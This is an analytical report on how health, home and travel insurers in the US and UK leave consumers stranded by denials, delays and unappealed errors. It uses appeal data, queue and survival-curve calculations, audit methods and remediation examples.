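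The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, plans to review how home and travel insurers oversee the third parties that handle their claims (Jones, 2025, *FCA expands insurance work in response to super complaint*). The FCA also says that 79% of people who make a claim are satisfied with how the insurer handled it, so failures in claims handling affect a minority.

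Nathan's case also shows how a correction can fail to take full effect. After his wife's oncologist sent the insurer more information, it agreed to pay for part of the testing, but Nathan still could not get a clear answer about what the family owed.

Other patients get a remedy too late. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* describes Jessica, who had a rare immune deficiency. Her insurer refused a treatment because she had not yet had a sufficiently life-threatening infection. She took about a dozen courses of antibiotics during the several months of her appeal, and eventually had to ask her US senator for help. In the survey research behind that account, 45% of patients who won an appeal but had postponed care said their condition got worse, though insurers' statistics count their appeals as successful.

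### How many people appeal

The latest figures that include numbers of cases are for 2024 and come from two KFF reports, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Marketplace plans are policies that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), and the second report covers those sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

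| | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Requests for approval before care | In-network claims after care |
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million (7.7%) | About 85 million (19%) |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 (11.5%) | At least 262,982 (0.3%) |
| Appeals that reversed the denial, fully or partly | 80.7% | 34% to 37% |
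| Denials not appealed | About 3.6 million | About 84.7 million |

Patients or their doctors appealed about one denial in nine in Medicare Advantage and about one in 320 in marketplace plans. Marketplace insurers reversed 34% to 37% of appealed denials. The rate is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of these denials, but the figure calculated from its totals is 63%. The government withholds counts below ten, which may explain the difference.

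The two columns don't allow a fair comparison of insurers, because a patient who needs approval before an operation has more reason to appeal than one whose doctor has sent the same bill twice. The last row also doesn't show how many consumers were stranded, since one patient can have many denied claims and some people accept a denial because it is right. A count of stranded consumers should clearly include people who tried to get a review and gave up after being transferred three times, and arguably those who never learned that they could ask for one.

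In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of ordinary prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage and 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's newer figures. These figures cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones, leave out urgent requests and are weighted by enrolment, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so a reported reversal rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

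### Why the reversal rate does not apply to everyone

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so the 80.7% rate does not show that 2.9 million of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed were wrong. The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit has the same limitation.

At the 2024 rates, 1,000 denials lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals. The other 885 denials are never reconsidered. If everyone appealed, the share of denials reversed could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those 885 appeals succeeded, to 98%, if all of them did. Appeal statistics cannot narrow this range, so someone has to review a sample of the unappealed cases.

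People with strong evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals would overstate how often other denials would be reversed. But some obstacles to appealing have little to do with the strength of a case. The American Medical Association's *Model act on insurer’s use of AI* (2025), a presentation to state lawmakers, reports that only 20% of doctors always appeal a denial. Their reasons for not appealing include the outcome they expect, a lack of resources and the urgency of care. Doctors who expect to lose may be leaving out weak cases, but a clinic without enough staff will leave strong cases unappealed too.

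Medicare Advantage patients leaving hospital show how much the rates vary by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises federal data from June 2024:

| Care refused | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |

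Patients appealed nursing facility denials least often and won most often. They may have appealed only the clearest mistakes, or insurers may have made more mistakes with this kind of care. Rates also differed between insurers, ranging from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG).

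A reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake on the information available. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may prefer to concede. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can concede most of them and still save money on the patients who never appeal.

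The pattern for skilled nursing is still worrying, because most denials are never appealed even though appeals almost always succeed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the admission requests in its review. naviHealth denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Across all the insurers reviewed, patients did not appeal 82% of denials. The inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused necessary care. These figures concern admissions, so they don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict.

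### Who does not appeal, and why

Many more people challenge a denial than file a formal appeal. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, about half of those who had a denial said they challenged it, but an earlier survey cited by KFF found that only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. Some of the gap is probably due to phone calls and resubmitted bills, which patients see as appeals but which aren't counted in the appeal statistics.

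People who did not challenge a denial often told the Commonwealth Fund that a challenge would make no difference, that they doubted they had the right to make one, or that they did not know whom to contact. In the survey KFF cites, only 34% of marketplace customers knew that they might be able to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Yaver's *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) surveyed 1,340 US adults and found that less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. The Scholars Strategy Network summary puts the gap at nine percentage points between people earning $25,000 a year and those earning $100,000. Patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were also less likely to appeal. Among those who did, people in worse health were less likely to win, so the process may be less useful to patients with the most at stake.

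Michal Horný and colleagues studied 51,299 denied claims and found that low-income patients and their doctors contested fewer denials and won less often when they did, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*. Education made no detectable difference, which fits Horný's suggestion that people in inflexible jobs cannot spend hours on the phone. Horný recommends an online form that people can fill in at any time of day.

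Patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups also contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only denials that were "unequivocally wrong". An adjustment to the reversal rate that suits one group may therefore be wrong for another.

Patients often depend on their doctors to appeal, but appealing costs doctors money. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost about half as much as the revenue at stake. On those figures, an appeal loses money on average unless it has at least an even chance of full payment. A hospital can spread this cost over thousands of claims more easily than a small clinic can. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) cites an estimate that more than two-thirds of denied claims are never resubmitted by providers.

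Automation may further favor insurers. Horný and Hoagland argue that it has made denials that insurers later reverse much cheaper to issue. AI can also help patients and doctors write appeals, but it cannot help someone who does not know they can appeal.

### A five-day stop and a 19-week queue

A queue can still strand people who do ask for a review. Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 120 cases a day and normally receives 100. If the insurer stops a faulty model for five days and the team receives 500 cases a day, the queue grows by 380 a day and reaches 1,900 by the time the model restarts. New cases then return to 100 a day, which leaves the team time for only 20 queued cases a day. It needs 95 working days, or 19 weeks, to clear the queue.

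That is about 133 calendar days to clear the queue, nearly three times the 45 days' notice in the roof example. But how long each person waits depends on the order in which the team takes the cases.

| How the team works | Time to clear the queue | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest cases first | 95 working days | 16 working days |
| New cases first, old ones in spare time | 95 working days | 95 working days |
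| Oldest first, with extra staff who raise output to 200 a day | 19 working days | 10 working days |
| Oldest first, but normal capacity is only 105 a day | 395 working days | 19 working days |

If the team takes the oldest cases first, the last person to join the queue during the stop has 1,900 cases ahead of them. At 120 cases a day, those take 16 working days, or about 22 calendar days. A homeowner who sends in the roofer's receipt on day 10 of the notice period would get an answer in time, but one who sends it on day 30 would lose the policy about a week before the underwriter opened the file. Taking cases in order of deadline could let both homeowners keep their cover.

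Putting new cases first can look good on a dashboard because the team answers 100 people a day on the day they write, which keeps the median response time short. But people whose cases date from the stop wait up to 19 weeks.

The last row of the table describes a team with almost no spare capacity. Its longest wait is only three days longer than the first team's, but its queue lasts more than a year and a half, and another stop during that time would add to an already long queue. Even for the first team, a second five-day stop halfway through its recovery would increase the queue to 2,850 cases and the longest wait to 24 working days, or nearly five weeks.

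### Protection while a case is open

A notice period keeps an existing customer's policy in force, but it usually keeps running while the customer disputes the decision. In a 45-day notice period, an underwriter's refusal on day 44 is timely by the definition used here but leaves the customer one day to shop for other cover. A notice period doesn't help people applying for a new policy, because they have no existing policy to keep in force.

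An extension during the review or a policy from an insurer of last resort can fill some of these gaps, though last-resort policies often cost more or cover less. Many life insurers temporarily cover applicants who pay the first premium when they apply. They usually cap the payout and exclude applicants who report certain illnesses, who are also the most likely to face a long review.

In health insurance, the most useful protection is often continued care during an appeal. While an internal appeal is open, federal rules require most private health plans to keep paying for a course of treatment they have already approved. A patient waiting to start treatment does not have this protection and can only ask for a faster decision. In an urgent case, the insurer generally has 72 hours to decide.

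Medicare Advantage patients can make a fast appeal when a plan decides to stop covering a nursing facility stay. They must receive written notice at least two days before cover ends. They then have until noon on the day before it ends to ask for an independent review. The reviewer normally decides by the end of the day after receiving the records. But if the reviewer agrees with the plan, the patient has to pay for any days after the date in the notice. A cautious family may take the patient home rather than risk the bill. A patient who wins can receive another notice soon afterwards and have to appeal again.

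Fast appeals of this kind don't help patients who are still in hospital waiting for a place in a nursing facility. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge for hospital stays, so a mistaken denial can add to their bill even if they win an appeal.

In an outside review, someone the insurer does not employ decides the case, and the insurer has to accept the decision. This review is automatic when a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a prior authorization denial, but marketplace customers have to request it. They did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, about once for every 14,500 denied claims. The Commonwealth Fund says that federal rules limit this review to denials based on medical necessity, which make up about 5% of all denials. A patient whose claim was refused as a duplicate may therefore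 be unable to get an outside review.

Outside review is also slow unless the case is urgent. Under the federal process, a reviewer can take up to 45 days to decide an ordinary health case, and the patient must usually finish the internal appeal first. British customers can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free complaints body. They must usually wait until the insurer has rejected the complaint or had eight weeks to answer it, which is 11 days longer than the notice period in the roof example.

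An appeal over care already received may not stop the provider from demanding payment. Some focus group participants said that providers had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still deciding. Oscar, whose claim for laboratory tests was denied, did not know how an unpaid bill might affect his credit, so he paid it and never appealed.

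## Tests that find stranded consumers

Oscar paid for his laboratory tests instead of appealing, so no count of appeals includes him. These counts also miss anyone who gives up after days of unanswered calls. An insurer needs a list of everyone who asked for help to find those whose requests were never resolved. It also has to re-examine denials that nobody disputed to find people like Oscar.

### A ledger that has to balance

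The list can add each person when they first ask for a quote, a payment, approval for treatment or a review of a decision. Each person must then always be in exactly one of five states: decided, open with time left, open past the deadline, withdrawn or unaccounted for. The five totals must add up to the number of people added. A case counts as decided only if the person got what they asked for or someone with authority refused it.

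Suppose 1,000 homeowners ask an insurer to reconsider a non-renewal. In the table, the first column of numbers comes from the insurer's software, and the second comes from staff who read the files and phoned the homeowners.

| State | In the software | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in time | 780 | 750 |
| Open, with time left | 90 | 90 |
| Open past the deadline, or decided too late | 35 | 45 |
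| Withdrawn by choice | 60 | 36 |
| Never got a decision | 0 | 79 |
| Unaccounted for | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

There were 124 stranded homeowners, but a manager who relied on the software would think there were 35, or 70 at most. Of the 780 "decided" cases, the software had closed 40 automatically after two weeks of silence, and underwriters had decided ten only after the policy ended. Of the 60 people who had supposedly withdrawn, 24 had given up trying to reach someone. Staff traced all 35 missing people. Underwriters had decided 20 of their cases under another reference number, and the other 15 had never reached an underwriter.

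The ledger is hard to build because each department identifies the same person differently. The quote system uses a quote reference and the claims system a claim number, while the phone system may have only the caller's number. If the homeowner with the repaired roof emails a receipt in August, phones in September and complains in October, the records might appear to show three people, two of whom never followed up.

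Staff can start by linking records that share a policy number, phone number or email address, and then check doubtful matches by hand. Missing a link makes one long wait look like several short ones. Staff may also wrongly merge a father and son who have the same name and address, so that the son's approval hides the father's unanswered claim. They should measure the wait from the earliest linked contact. Applicants are the hardest to follow, since they have no policy number and many abandon a quote because they found a cheaper one. An insurer can keep the list manageable by including only the quotes that a model refused, referred or failed to price.

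Insurers can also lose track of claims they send to contractors. All 23 home and travel insurers in the FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) outsourced at least part of their claims handling, and some did not consistently receive data from their contractors. The ledger should list a claim as unaccounted for if it goes to a contractor and never comes back.

### Withdrawn and closed cases

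The FCA also looked at 118,890 storm claims that the home insurers received in 2024. Insurers paid 32% of them and rejected 49%. The other 19%, about 22,600 claims, were "walkaways", in which the customer did not continue the claim. At five insurers, walkaways made up more than a quarter of storm claims.

The FCA saw a valid reason under the policy for not paying most of the rejected and abandoned claims. A customer who learns that the damage costs less than the excess (the part of a loss the customer bears) has little reason to continue. But if even one in ten abandoned claims was valid, more than 2,000 households would have given up a good claim in one year.

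The definition of a claim also matters. The FCA's published data include everyone who reports a loss, and the FCA counts losses the policy does not cover as declined claims, according to its *Response to Which?'s super‑complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025). The regulator has been considering how to distinguish declined claims from enquiries, and an FCA official said in September that it was still looking at the definitions (McGee, 2026, *FCA looking to address issues on claims definitions*).

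Suppose 1,000 people report a loss. The insurer pays 700, rejects 200 in writing and tells 100 by phone that they have no cover. Its acceptance rate is 70%. If it reclassifies the phone calls as enquiries, the rate rises to 78%, although nobody has received a better answer. Some of those 100 callers may have been given a wrong answer by someone with no authority to give it, so a ledger should include them even if the published statistics do not.

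A "closed" status is no more reliable, because software can close a file when a timer runs out, when it resembles another file or when the case moves to a different team and gets a new number and start date. An insurer can guard against this by counting a case as decided only if the record shows who decided it, what they decided and when. Someone should also read a random sample of closed files each month. If a timer closes one case in 20, a sample of 50 files would usually reveal it, with about an 8% chance of missing it altogether.

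### Average times and survival curves

Insurers commonly track the average time they take to close a case. Suppose 100 people ask for a review on the same day. The insurer closes 80 cases on day 5, and 20 are still open on day 60. The average is five days because it leaves out the open cases, and it would be the same if the insurer had lost those 20 files.

The average also rises when the insurer clears old cases. If staff decide the 20 old cases on day 61, the average rises to 16.2 days. A manager with a target of seven days would therefore report a better figure by leaving those cases undecided.

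A *survival curve* avoids this by showing the share of cases still undecided after each number of days. In this example, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 20% on day 5 and then stays flat. The long flat stretch is the sign of stranding, because nobody is deciding the remaining cases.

Real cases start on different days, so some have been open for only a short time. Suppose a second group of 100 people asked for a review ten days ago, and the insurer has again decided 80 cases on day 5. In the first group, the insurer decided five more cases on day 30, leaving 15 open. If the insurer leaves out the second group's 20 open cases, the expected share of people still waiting at day 30 is 15 out of 180, or 8%. This is far too low because it keeps the second group's quick decisions but discards its slow cases.

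The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each case for as long as the insurer has been able to watch it. On each day when the insurer decides any cases, it divides the number decided, *d*, by the number that were open and under observation just before, *n*. It then multiplies together the shares that remain:

*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …*

On day 5 the insurer decided 160 of 200 cases, leaving 20% undecided. By day 30 it could observe only the 20 older cases, and it decided five of them. The estimated share still undecided is 0.20 × (1 − 5/20), or 15%, which matches the actual share in the older group.

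The method assumes that people whose follow-up ends early would have fared like those who are still followed. That is reasonable for recent cases, but not for people who withdraw because they are tired of waiting. If ten of the 20 older cases had ended in withdrawal on day 20, treating them like recent cases would lower the estimate to 10%, while counting them as undecided would keep it at 15%. An insurer should calculate both figures and, if the gap is large, phone some of the people who withdrew.

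Elapsed days don't show how much time each homeowner has left, because one who sends in a receipt late in the notice period is closer to the deadline than one who sends it early. A second curve can plot the share of homeowners still waiting for a decision against the days left until each one's deadline. The most important value is the share still waiting at the deadline.

### Wrong denials that nobody appealed

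The insurer has to audit a random sample of denials that nobody appealed to estimate how many people accepted a wrong one. A ledger of requests leaves these people out because they never asked for anything.

Suppose a health insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients or their doctors appeal 120 of them, and the insurer reverses 96. The insurer then draws a random sample of 200 from the 880 unappealed denials and asks experienced clinicians to decide those cases from scratch. The clinicians find that 30 of the 200 denials are wrong.

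| | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors that appeals corrected | 96 |
| Share of audited denials that were wrong | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Estimated errors among the 880 unappealed denials | 132 |
| Plausible range for that estimate | 88 to 176 |
| Estimated errors in total | 228 |
| Share of errors that nobody corrected | 58% |

The range comes from the sample size. With 30 errors in 200, the true error rate is probably between 10% and 20%, so the share of errors that went uncorrected is probably between 48% and 65%. Applying the 80% success rate of appeals to everyone who did not appeal would have given an estimate of 704 hidden errors instead of 132, and assuming that none of these people had a case would have given an estimate of zero.

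The estimate is reliable only if the sample is random, so nobody at the insurer may set aside awkward files. All 96 reversals must also be true corrections, and all 24 upheld denials must be right. An upheld denial can be wrong, as with Van Terheyden's vitamin D test, so a careful audit would include some upheld denials too.

The auditors also have to be right, and their mistakes affect the result a good deal. Let *s* be the share of wrong denials that they recognise and *f* the share of right denials that they wrongly criticise. If they mark a share *a* of the sample as wrong, the corrected error rate is

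*(a − f) ÷ (s − f)*

With perfect auditors, the corrected rate is 15%. If they wrongly criticise 5% of right denials, it falls to 10.5%, or about 93 hidden errors. If they criticise no right denials but recognise three-quarters of the wrong ones, it rises to 20%, or 176 hidden errors. The insurer can estimate *s* and *f* by having a second team re-decide some of the audited files.

Incomplete files are probably the biggest source of missed errors. If a test result never reached the insurer, a denial may look correct to an auditor who reads only the file. Auditors should therefore ask the doctor or patient what is missing, at least for part of the sample. This slows the audit, but people who appeal can supply missing documents, and comparing them with people who did not appeal is unfair unless both groups have that chance.

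Such audits are practical on a large scale. Coding experts and physicians reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. When the question was clinical, the team counted care as necessary only after a panel of three physicians agreed that it was. The sample included denials that patients had appealed, so the 13% is not an estimate of unchallenged errors alone.

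Regulators have often not done this kind of check. In Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, many states hire private insurers to manage care. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) found that the 115 insurers it reviewed refused one request in eight in 2019, and that 12 of them refused more than a quarter. It also found that most state agencies did not routinely review a sample of the denials. According to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, 15 states did not collect data on denials for oversight. Some of the states that checked denials did so only after a dispute or complaint, so those checks could not find people who never complained.

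### Test customers and mystery shoppers

Audits examine cases that left a file, but a person turned away by a chatbot may have left almost no record, so the insurer has to test the route consumers take. With a *test customer*, staff create a dummy policy or application and send it through the real systems. With *mystery shopping*, a trained person contacts the insurer as an ordinary customer would and records what happens. Both methods test whether a consumer can reach a reviewer at all, unlike seeded cases, which are placed directly in the reviewer's queue.

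The shopper should have only what a real customer would have, like the tester who emails a roofer's receipt, but should also try the phone number on the notice, the website, the chatbot and the post on different days. The test succeeds only if someone with authority decides the case before the deadline, and an agent's promise to call back does not count until the call comes.

Testers can also look for unequal treatment by pairing calls that differ in one respect. In a hypothetical test, shoppers make 30 calls in English and 30 in Spanish with the same facts. They reach an underwriter in 27 of the English calls and 18 of the Spanish ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, but with so few calls the true gap could be from about 9 to 51 points. This estimate is too imprecise for ranking call centres, but good enough to justify fixing the Spanish line now.

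Some British insurers already test customers' journeys through their claims process. The FCA found that firms that checked their contractors in several ways, such as journey tests, audits and samples of claims, were more likely to find problems and act on them. Better overall management may partly explain this.

Mystery shopping has limits. Shoppers are usually healthy, patient and free for the afternoon, unlike someone who is ill or whose kitchen is flooded. They should not fake a medical emergency, because they might take a nurse's time from a real patient. They also should not submit false claims to a company that has not agreed to the test. A regulator can avoid both problems by having the insurer's compliance team set up dummy policies without telling the staff who answer the phones.

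### Calling people who fell silent

Consumers who stop replying to an insurer are the best people to ask why they stopped. Suppose 300 people stopped replying before they got a decision. The insurer picks 100 at random and reaches 60, of whom 18 say they gave up because nobody with authority would talk to them. That is 30% of those who answered, but the insurer cannot assume the other 40 are similar. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 40 gave up for this reason, to 58%, if all of them did.

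Callers should narrow that range by trying evenings and weekends, sending a text or letter first, and using an interpreter where the file indicates a need for one. People are wary of unexpected calls that ask for policy details, so the message should invite them to ring the number on their policy documents. The first question should be open, such as "What happened after you contacted us?", because a list of reasons will prompt people to pick one.

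The caller also needs the power to reopen the case, or at least to send it straight to someone who can. Otherwise the insurer will ask stranded consumers about their experience and still leave them without help.

### Comparing groups of consumers

An insurer can meet its overall target for timely reviews while leaving one group waiting far more often than the rest. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a review, and 500 of them need an interpreter. At the deadline, 22% of those 500 are still waiting, compared with 3% of the other 9,500. The overall figure is just under 4%, which looks acceptable, but a separate survival curve for each group would show the difference.

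The same comparison is worth making by disability, age and channel. An online form may work well for most people but be unusable with a screen reader. Older customers may write letters that take a week to reach the right team. They are also more likely to phone, so the insurer should compare older and younger customers within each channel before it attributes a difference to age.

Many insurers do not have the data to monitor outcomes for vulnerable customers, such as people with a serious illness or a recent bereavement. Of the 23 insurers in the FCA's review, 12 had enough information to do this, two did no specific monitoring, and the other nine had inadequate information or were still working on collecting it. Some insurers identified a vulnerable customer but did not record this on the claims system, so the next employee to open the file did not know the customer was vulnerable.

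Recording needs rather than diagnoses makes this easier. A note such as "needs large print" or "needs more time on the phone" is less intrusive than a medical history and more useful to the person who answers. Customers who never mention a need will still be missing from the records, so an insurer should also compare neighbourhoods or use an anonymous survey.

Comparing denial rates between groups can help identify which decisions to review, but it can't explain why the rates differ. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Nursing home residents already receive some care where they live, so the insurers may have had sound reasons for some denials, or they may have wrongly assumed that residents needed nothing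 more. An audit of denials from both groups could distinguish between these explanations. OIG asked the federal government to investigate the difference.

### What complaints miss

Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal failures that analysts would not have anticipated. One justified complaint is reason enough to look for other consumers with the same problem. But the number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so an insurer that hides its complaints address will receive fewer complaints even though its service has become worse.

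Surveys reach people who never complained. The FCA's survey of UK adults found that 40% of people who had claimed on combined buildings and contents insurance had a problem with their most recent claim. Among people who had claimed on any general insurance in the two years to 2024, 8.8% said the process took too long, 8.1% had poor service or communication from the insurer, and 2.5% mentioned a rejection. A test that counts only rejections would therefore miss most of the problems claimants report. These figures cover customers who remember making a claim, and may leave out people who gave up too early to think of themselves as having made one.

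The FCA lists fewer complaints about claims and better satisfaction scores among the signs that its work on home and travel insurance is succeeding. The satisfaction scores are needed to interpret the complaint numbers. Complaints open at the Financial Ombudsman Service rose between 2021 and 2023 and then fell slightly, and that fall could mean better service or more people giving up. Hughes (2026) reports in *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact* that the ombudsman told members of the House of Lords it was too early to say whether new consumer rules had reduced complaints.

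Complaint counts are only a partial signal of stranded consumers, and regulators may not receive them. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI, 2025), a trade association, proposed removing complaint tracking from the first exhibit of an early draft of the NAIC's supplement and limiting regulators' initial request to that exhibit. With both changes, an examiner could have completed an inquiry without seeing how many customers had complained about an insurer's AI. ACLI's concern about unfocused requests is understandable, but a complaint count is among the least burdensome things an insurer could provide.

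### Public data on outcomes

Published figures could help outsiders find stranded consumers without relying on insurers' own tests. US and British sources each provide part of what a ledger would contain.

**US prior authorization reports.** Since March 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and many marketplace insurers to publish yearly figures on the share of prior authorization requests they approve and deny, and on the mean and median time from request to decision. These times leave out requests that are still undecided.

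A mean decision time well above the median suggests that some patients wait much longer than the rest, though it doesn't show how many requests missed the deadline. If 95 of 100 requests take one day and five take 30 days, the median is one day and the mean is 2.45 days. The difference between the mean and the median matters more now that Medicare Advantage insurers have seven days to decide an ordinary request, down from 14 in 2025.

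The reports also combine all services, which hides high refusal rates for particular ones. KFF notes that in separate federal data, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with under 8% across all services. KFF also could not find the marketplace report of CVS, which had 5% of that market.

The next reports should be easier to find and more detailed. In July the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, said it would not treat a report as public if visitors could not reach it through ordinary website navigation. It also told insurers it expects them to include the counts behind their percentages. A proposed rule would require those counts and the number of requests insurers still refuse after an appeal, but not a breakdown by service.

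HHS OIG recommends that CMS go further and collect a record of each request, including the type of service and any contractor that handled it. With the dates of each request and decision, CMS could use these records to draw a survival curve for every insurer and contractor. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

Detailed data can help regulators decide where to end prior authorization. KFF reports that in 2025 Massachusetts made insurers supply counts for each type of service. The state then barred them from requiring prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including some for which they received many requests and approved most. Patients no longer have to wait for approval of those services. Plans that private employers fund themselves, however, publish no data on prior authorization.

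**The NAIC's market conduct statements.** Home and car insurers file a Market Conduct Annual Statement for each state. They report how many claims were open at the start of the year, how many arrived, how many they closed with and without payment, and how many were open at the end. They also group closed claims by how long they took. An examiner can check that the numbers balance and ask about claims that have been open for months.

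But claims "closed without payment" include correct refusals, losses below the deductible and claims that customers gave up on. The statement counts non-renewals but not how many owners objected or got an answer, so the homeowner with the receipt appears only as one more non-renewal. Individual companies' filings are generally confidential, and the public sees mainly statewide summaries.

**UK monitoring under the Consumer Duty.** The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The FCA publishes the share of claims that insurers accept for each product, which in 2024 ranged from 99% for motor insurance to 63% for buildings-only home insurance. It acknowledges that these figures are not a full picture, and also uses complaints, ombudsman decisions and its own survey. The survey is the most useful of these for finding stranded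 consumers because it questions people directly instead of reviewing case files, but it cannot identify which cases to reopen.

Parliament and the regulator both seem dissatisfied with progress. *Lords Committee demands FCA goes further and faster on home, travel insurance* (Simms, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee urged the FCA in October to go "further and faster". *FCA and FOS tell insurers to take ownership of claims delays* (Hughes, 2026) reports that, a month later, the FCA and the ombudsman told insurers to take more responsibility for claims handling and warned about delays. The regulator could make delays much easier to see by publishing the share of claims still open after 30, 90 and 180 days alongside the acceptance rate.

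### When an alert should sound

An insurer that finds a stranded consumer should help that person at once. It also needs a threshold for deciding when several cases point to a wider fault. Suppose an average of three people a week normally pass their deadline without a decision, with the number varying by chance. The table shows the effects of different thresholds.

| Alert when the weekly count reaches | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to an alert if the rate doubles |
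|---|---|---|
| 6 | One every 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 8 | One every 84 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 | One every 17 years | 12 weeks |

A threshold of six seems best, since a false alarm takes up perhaps a day of an analyst's time, while a late alarm can leave people without cover. The insurer should still ask why three people a week is normal, because a threshold set from past performance won't flag a problem that has become routine.

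In the FCA's review, 11 of the 23 insurers could show that they had suitable thresholds and reviewed them, while the other 12 had shortcomings. Some had no threshold for certain measures, some used industry benchmarks without considering whether these suited their own customers, and some relied on one person's judgment of the risk. Figures for a whole product also hid problems within it.

Even a good alert doesn't help consumers unless someone has to act on it. One insurer missed its main service targets throughout 2024 and upheld 70% of complaints about its claims service, yet it cut its seasonal claims staff and left several posts empty. An alert should therefore name a person who must act and set a deadline. If that person misses the deadline, the matter should go automatically to someone who can pause the model or hire more reviewers.

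### Correcting past decisions

Correcting only the complainant's case does not help other consumers with the same problem. In the audit example, correcting the 30 wrong denials in the sample would leave about 102 others. Re-deciding all 880 files would find most of them, but a narrower search may be quicker. If 18 of the 30 errors came from one rule about missing test results, and that rule produced 110 of the 880 denials, those 110 files should contain about 79 of the estimated 132 errors. The insurer can reopen those files first and then decide whether to search the other 770, where about one denial in 15 is probably wrong.

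The search has to go back to when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. Staff can trace the affected files by model version and input date, as they can after a model stop, and also by reason code or contractor. According to the FCA, one British insurer lowered the wind speed it required for a storm claim so that it could consider more claims. A change like that helps earlier claimants only if the insurer also reviews the claims it rejected under the old limit.

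Regulators can require insurers to search past claims on a large scale. The FCA secured £200 million, an average of about £740 each, for 270,000 motorists whose insurers had underpaid them for stolen or written-off cars. After its home insurance review, it asked 13 of the 15 insurers to re-examine how they had handled storm claims, cash settlements or both. The FCA has not attributed these problems to AI, but a faulty valuation model would call for the same kind of search.

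Insurers should reopen cases without waiting for customers to apply. If an insurer invites 1,000 underpaid people to claim what it owes them and 300 reply, the other 700 get nothing, and they are likely to include many of the people who didn't appeal originally. An insurer that already knows the right amount can pay it without asking for a claim. If it needs more facts, it should ask one specific question and leave the original decision open until it has tried to reach the person another way.

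The right remedy depends on what the customer did after the wrong decision. Suppose a homeowner wrongly lost a policy that would have cost $950 and bought one from an insurer of last resort for $2,300. Reinstating the old policy now might leave the homeowner paying for two. A better remedy is to reimburse the extra $1,350, offer to take the homeowner back at renewal, and pay for any loss that the old policy would have covered and the new one did not. A patient who went without treatment needs an urgent decision about the care that would help now, which may differ from what the doctor requested six months ago.

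One home insurer told the FCA that it reopens a claim if a customer who chose cash then has trouble getting the repairs done. This is a sensible rule for corrected decisions too, because a payment that the insurer considered sufficient may not be enough to hire a builder.

The case should stay open in the ledger until someone confirms that the correction reached the customer. For a policy, they check that cover is active and that the mortgage lender has cancelled any insurance it bought for the house. For a medical bill, they check that the provider has stopped asking the patient for money and that no debt collector has started to. For a payment, they check that the money arrived. If the insurer posts 1,000 cheques and 130 are still uncashed after 60 days, those 130 cases stay open. Some of those customers will have moved since the first wrong letter, so posting another cheque to the same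 address will not help them.
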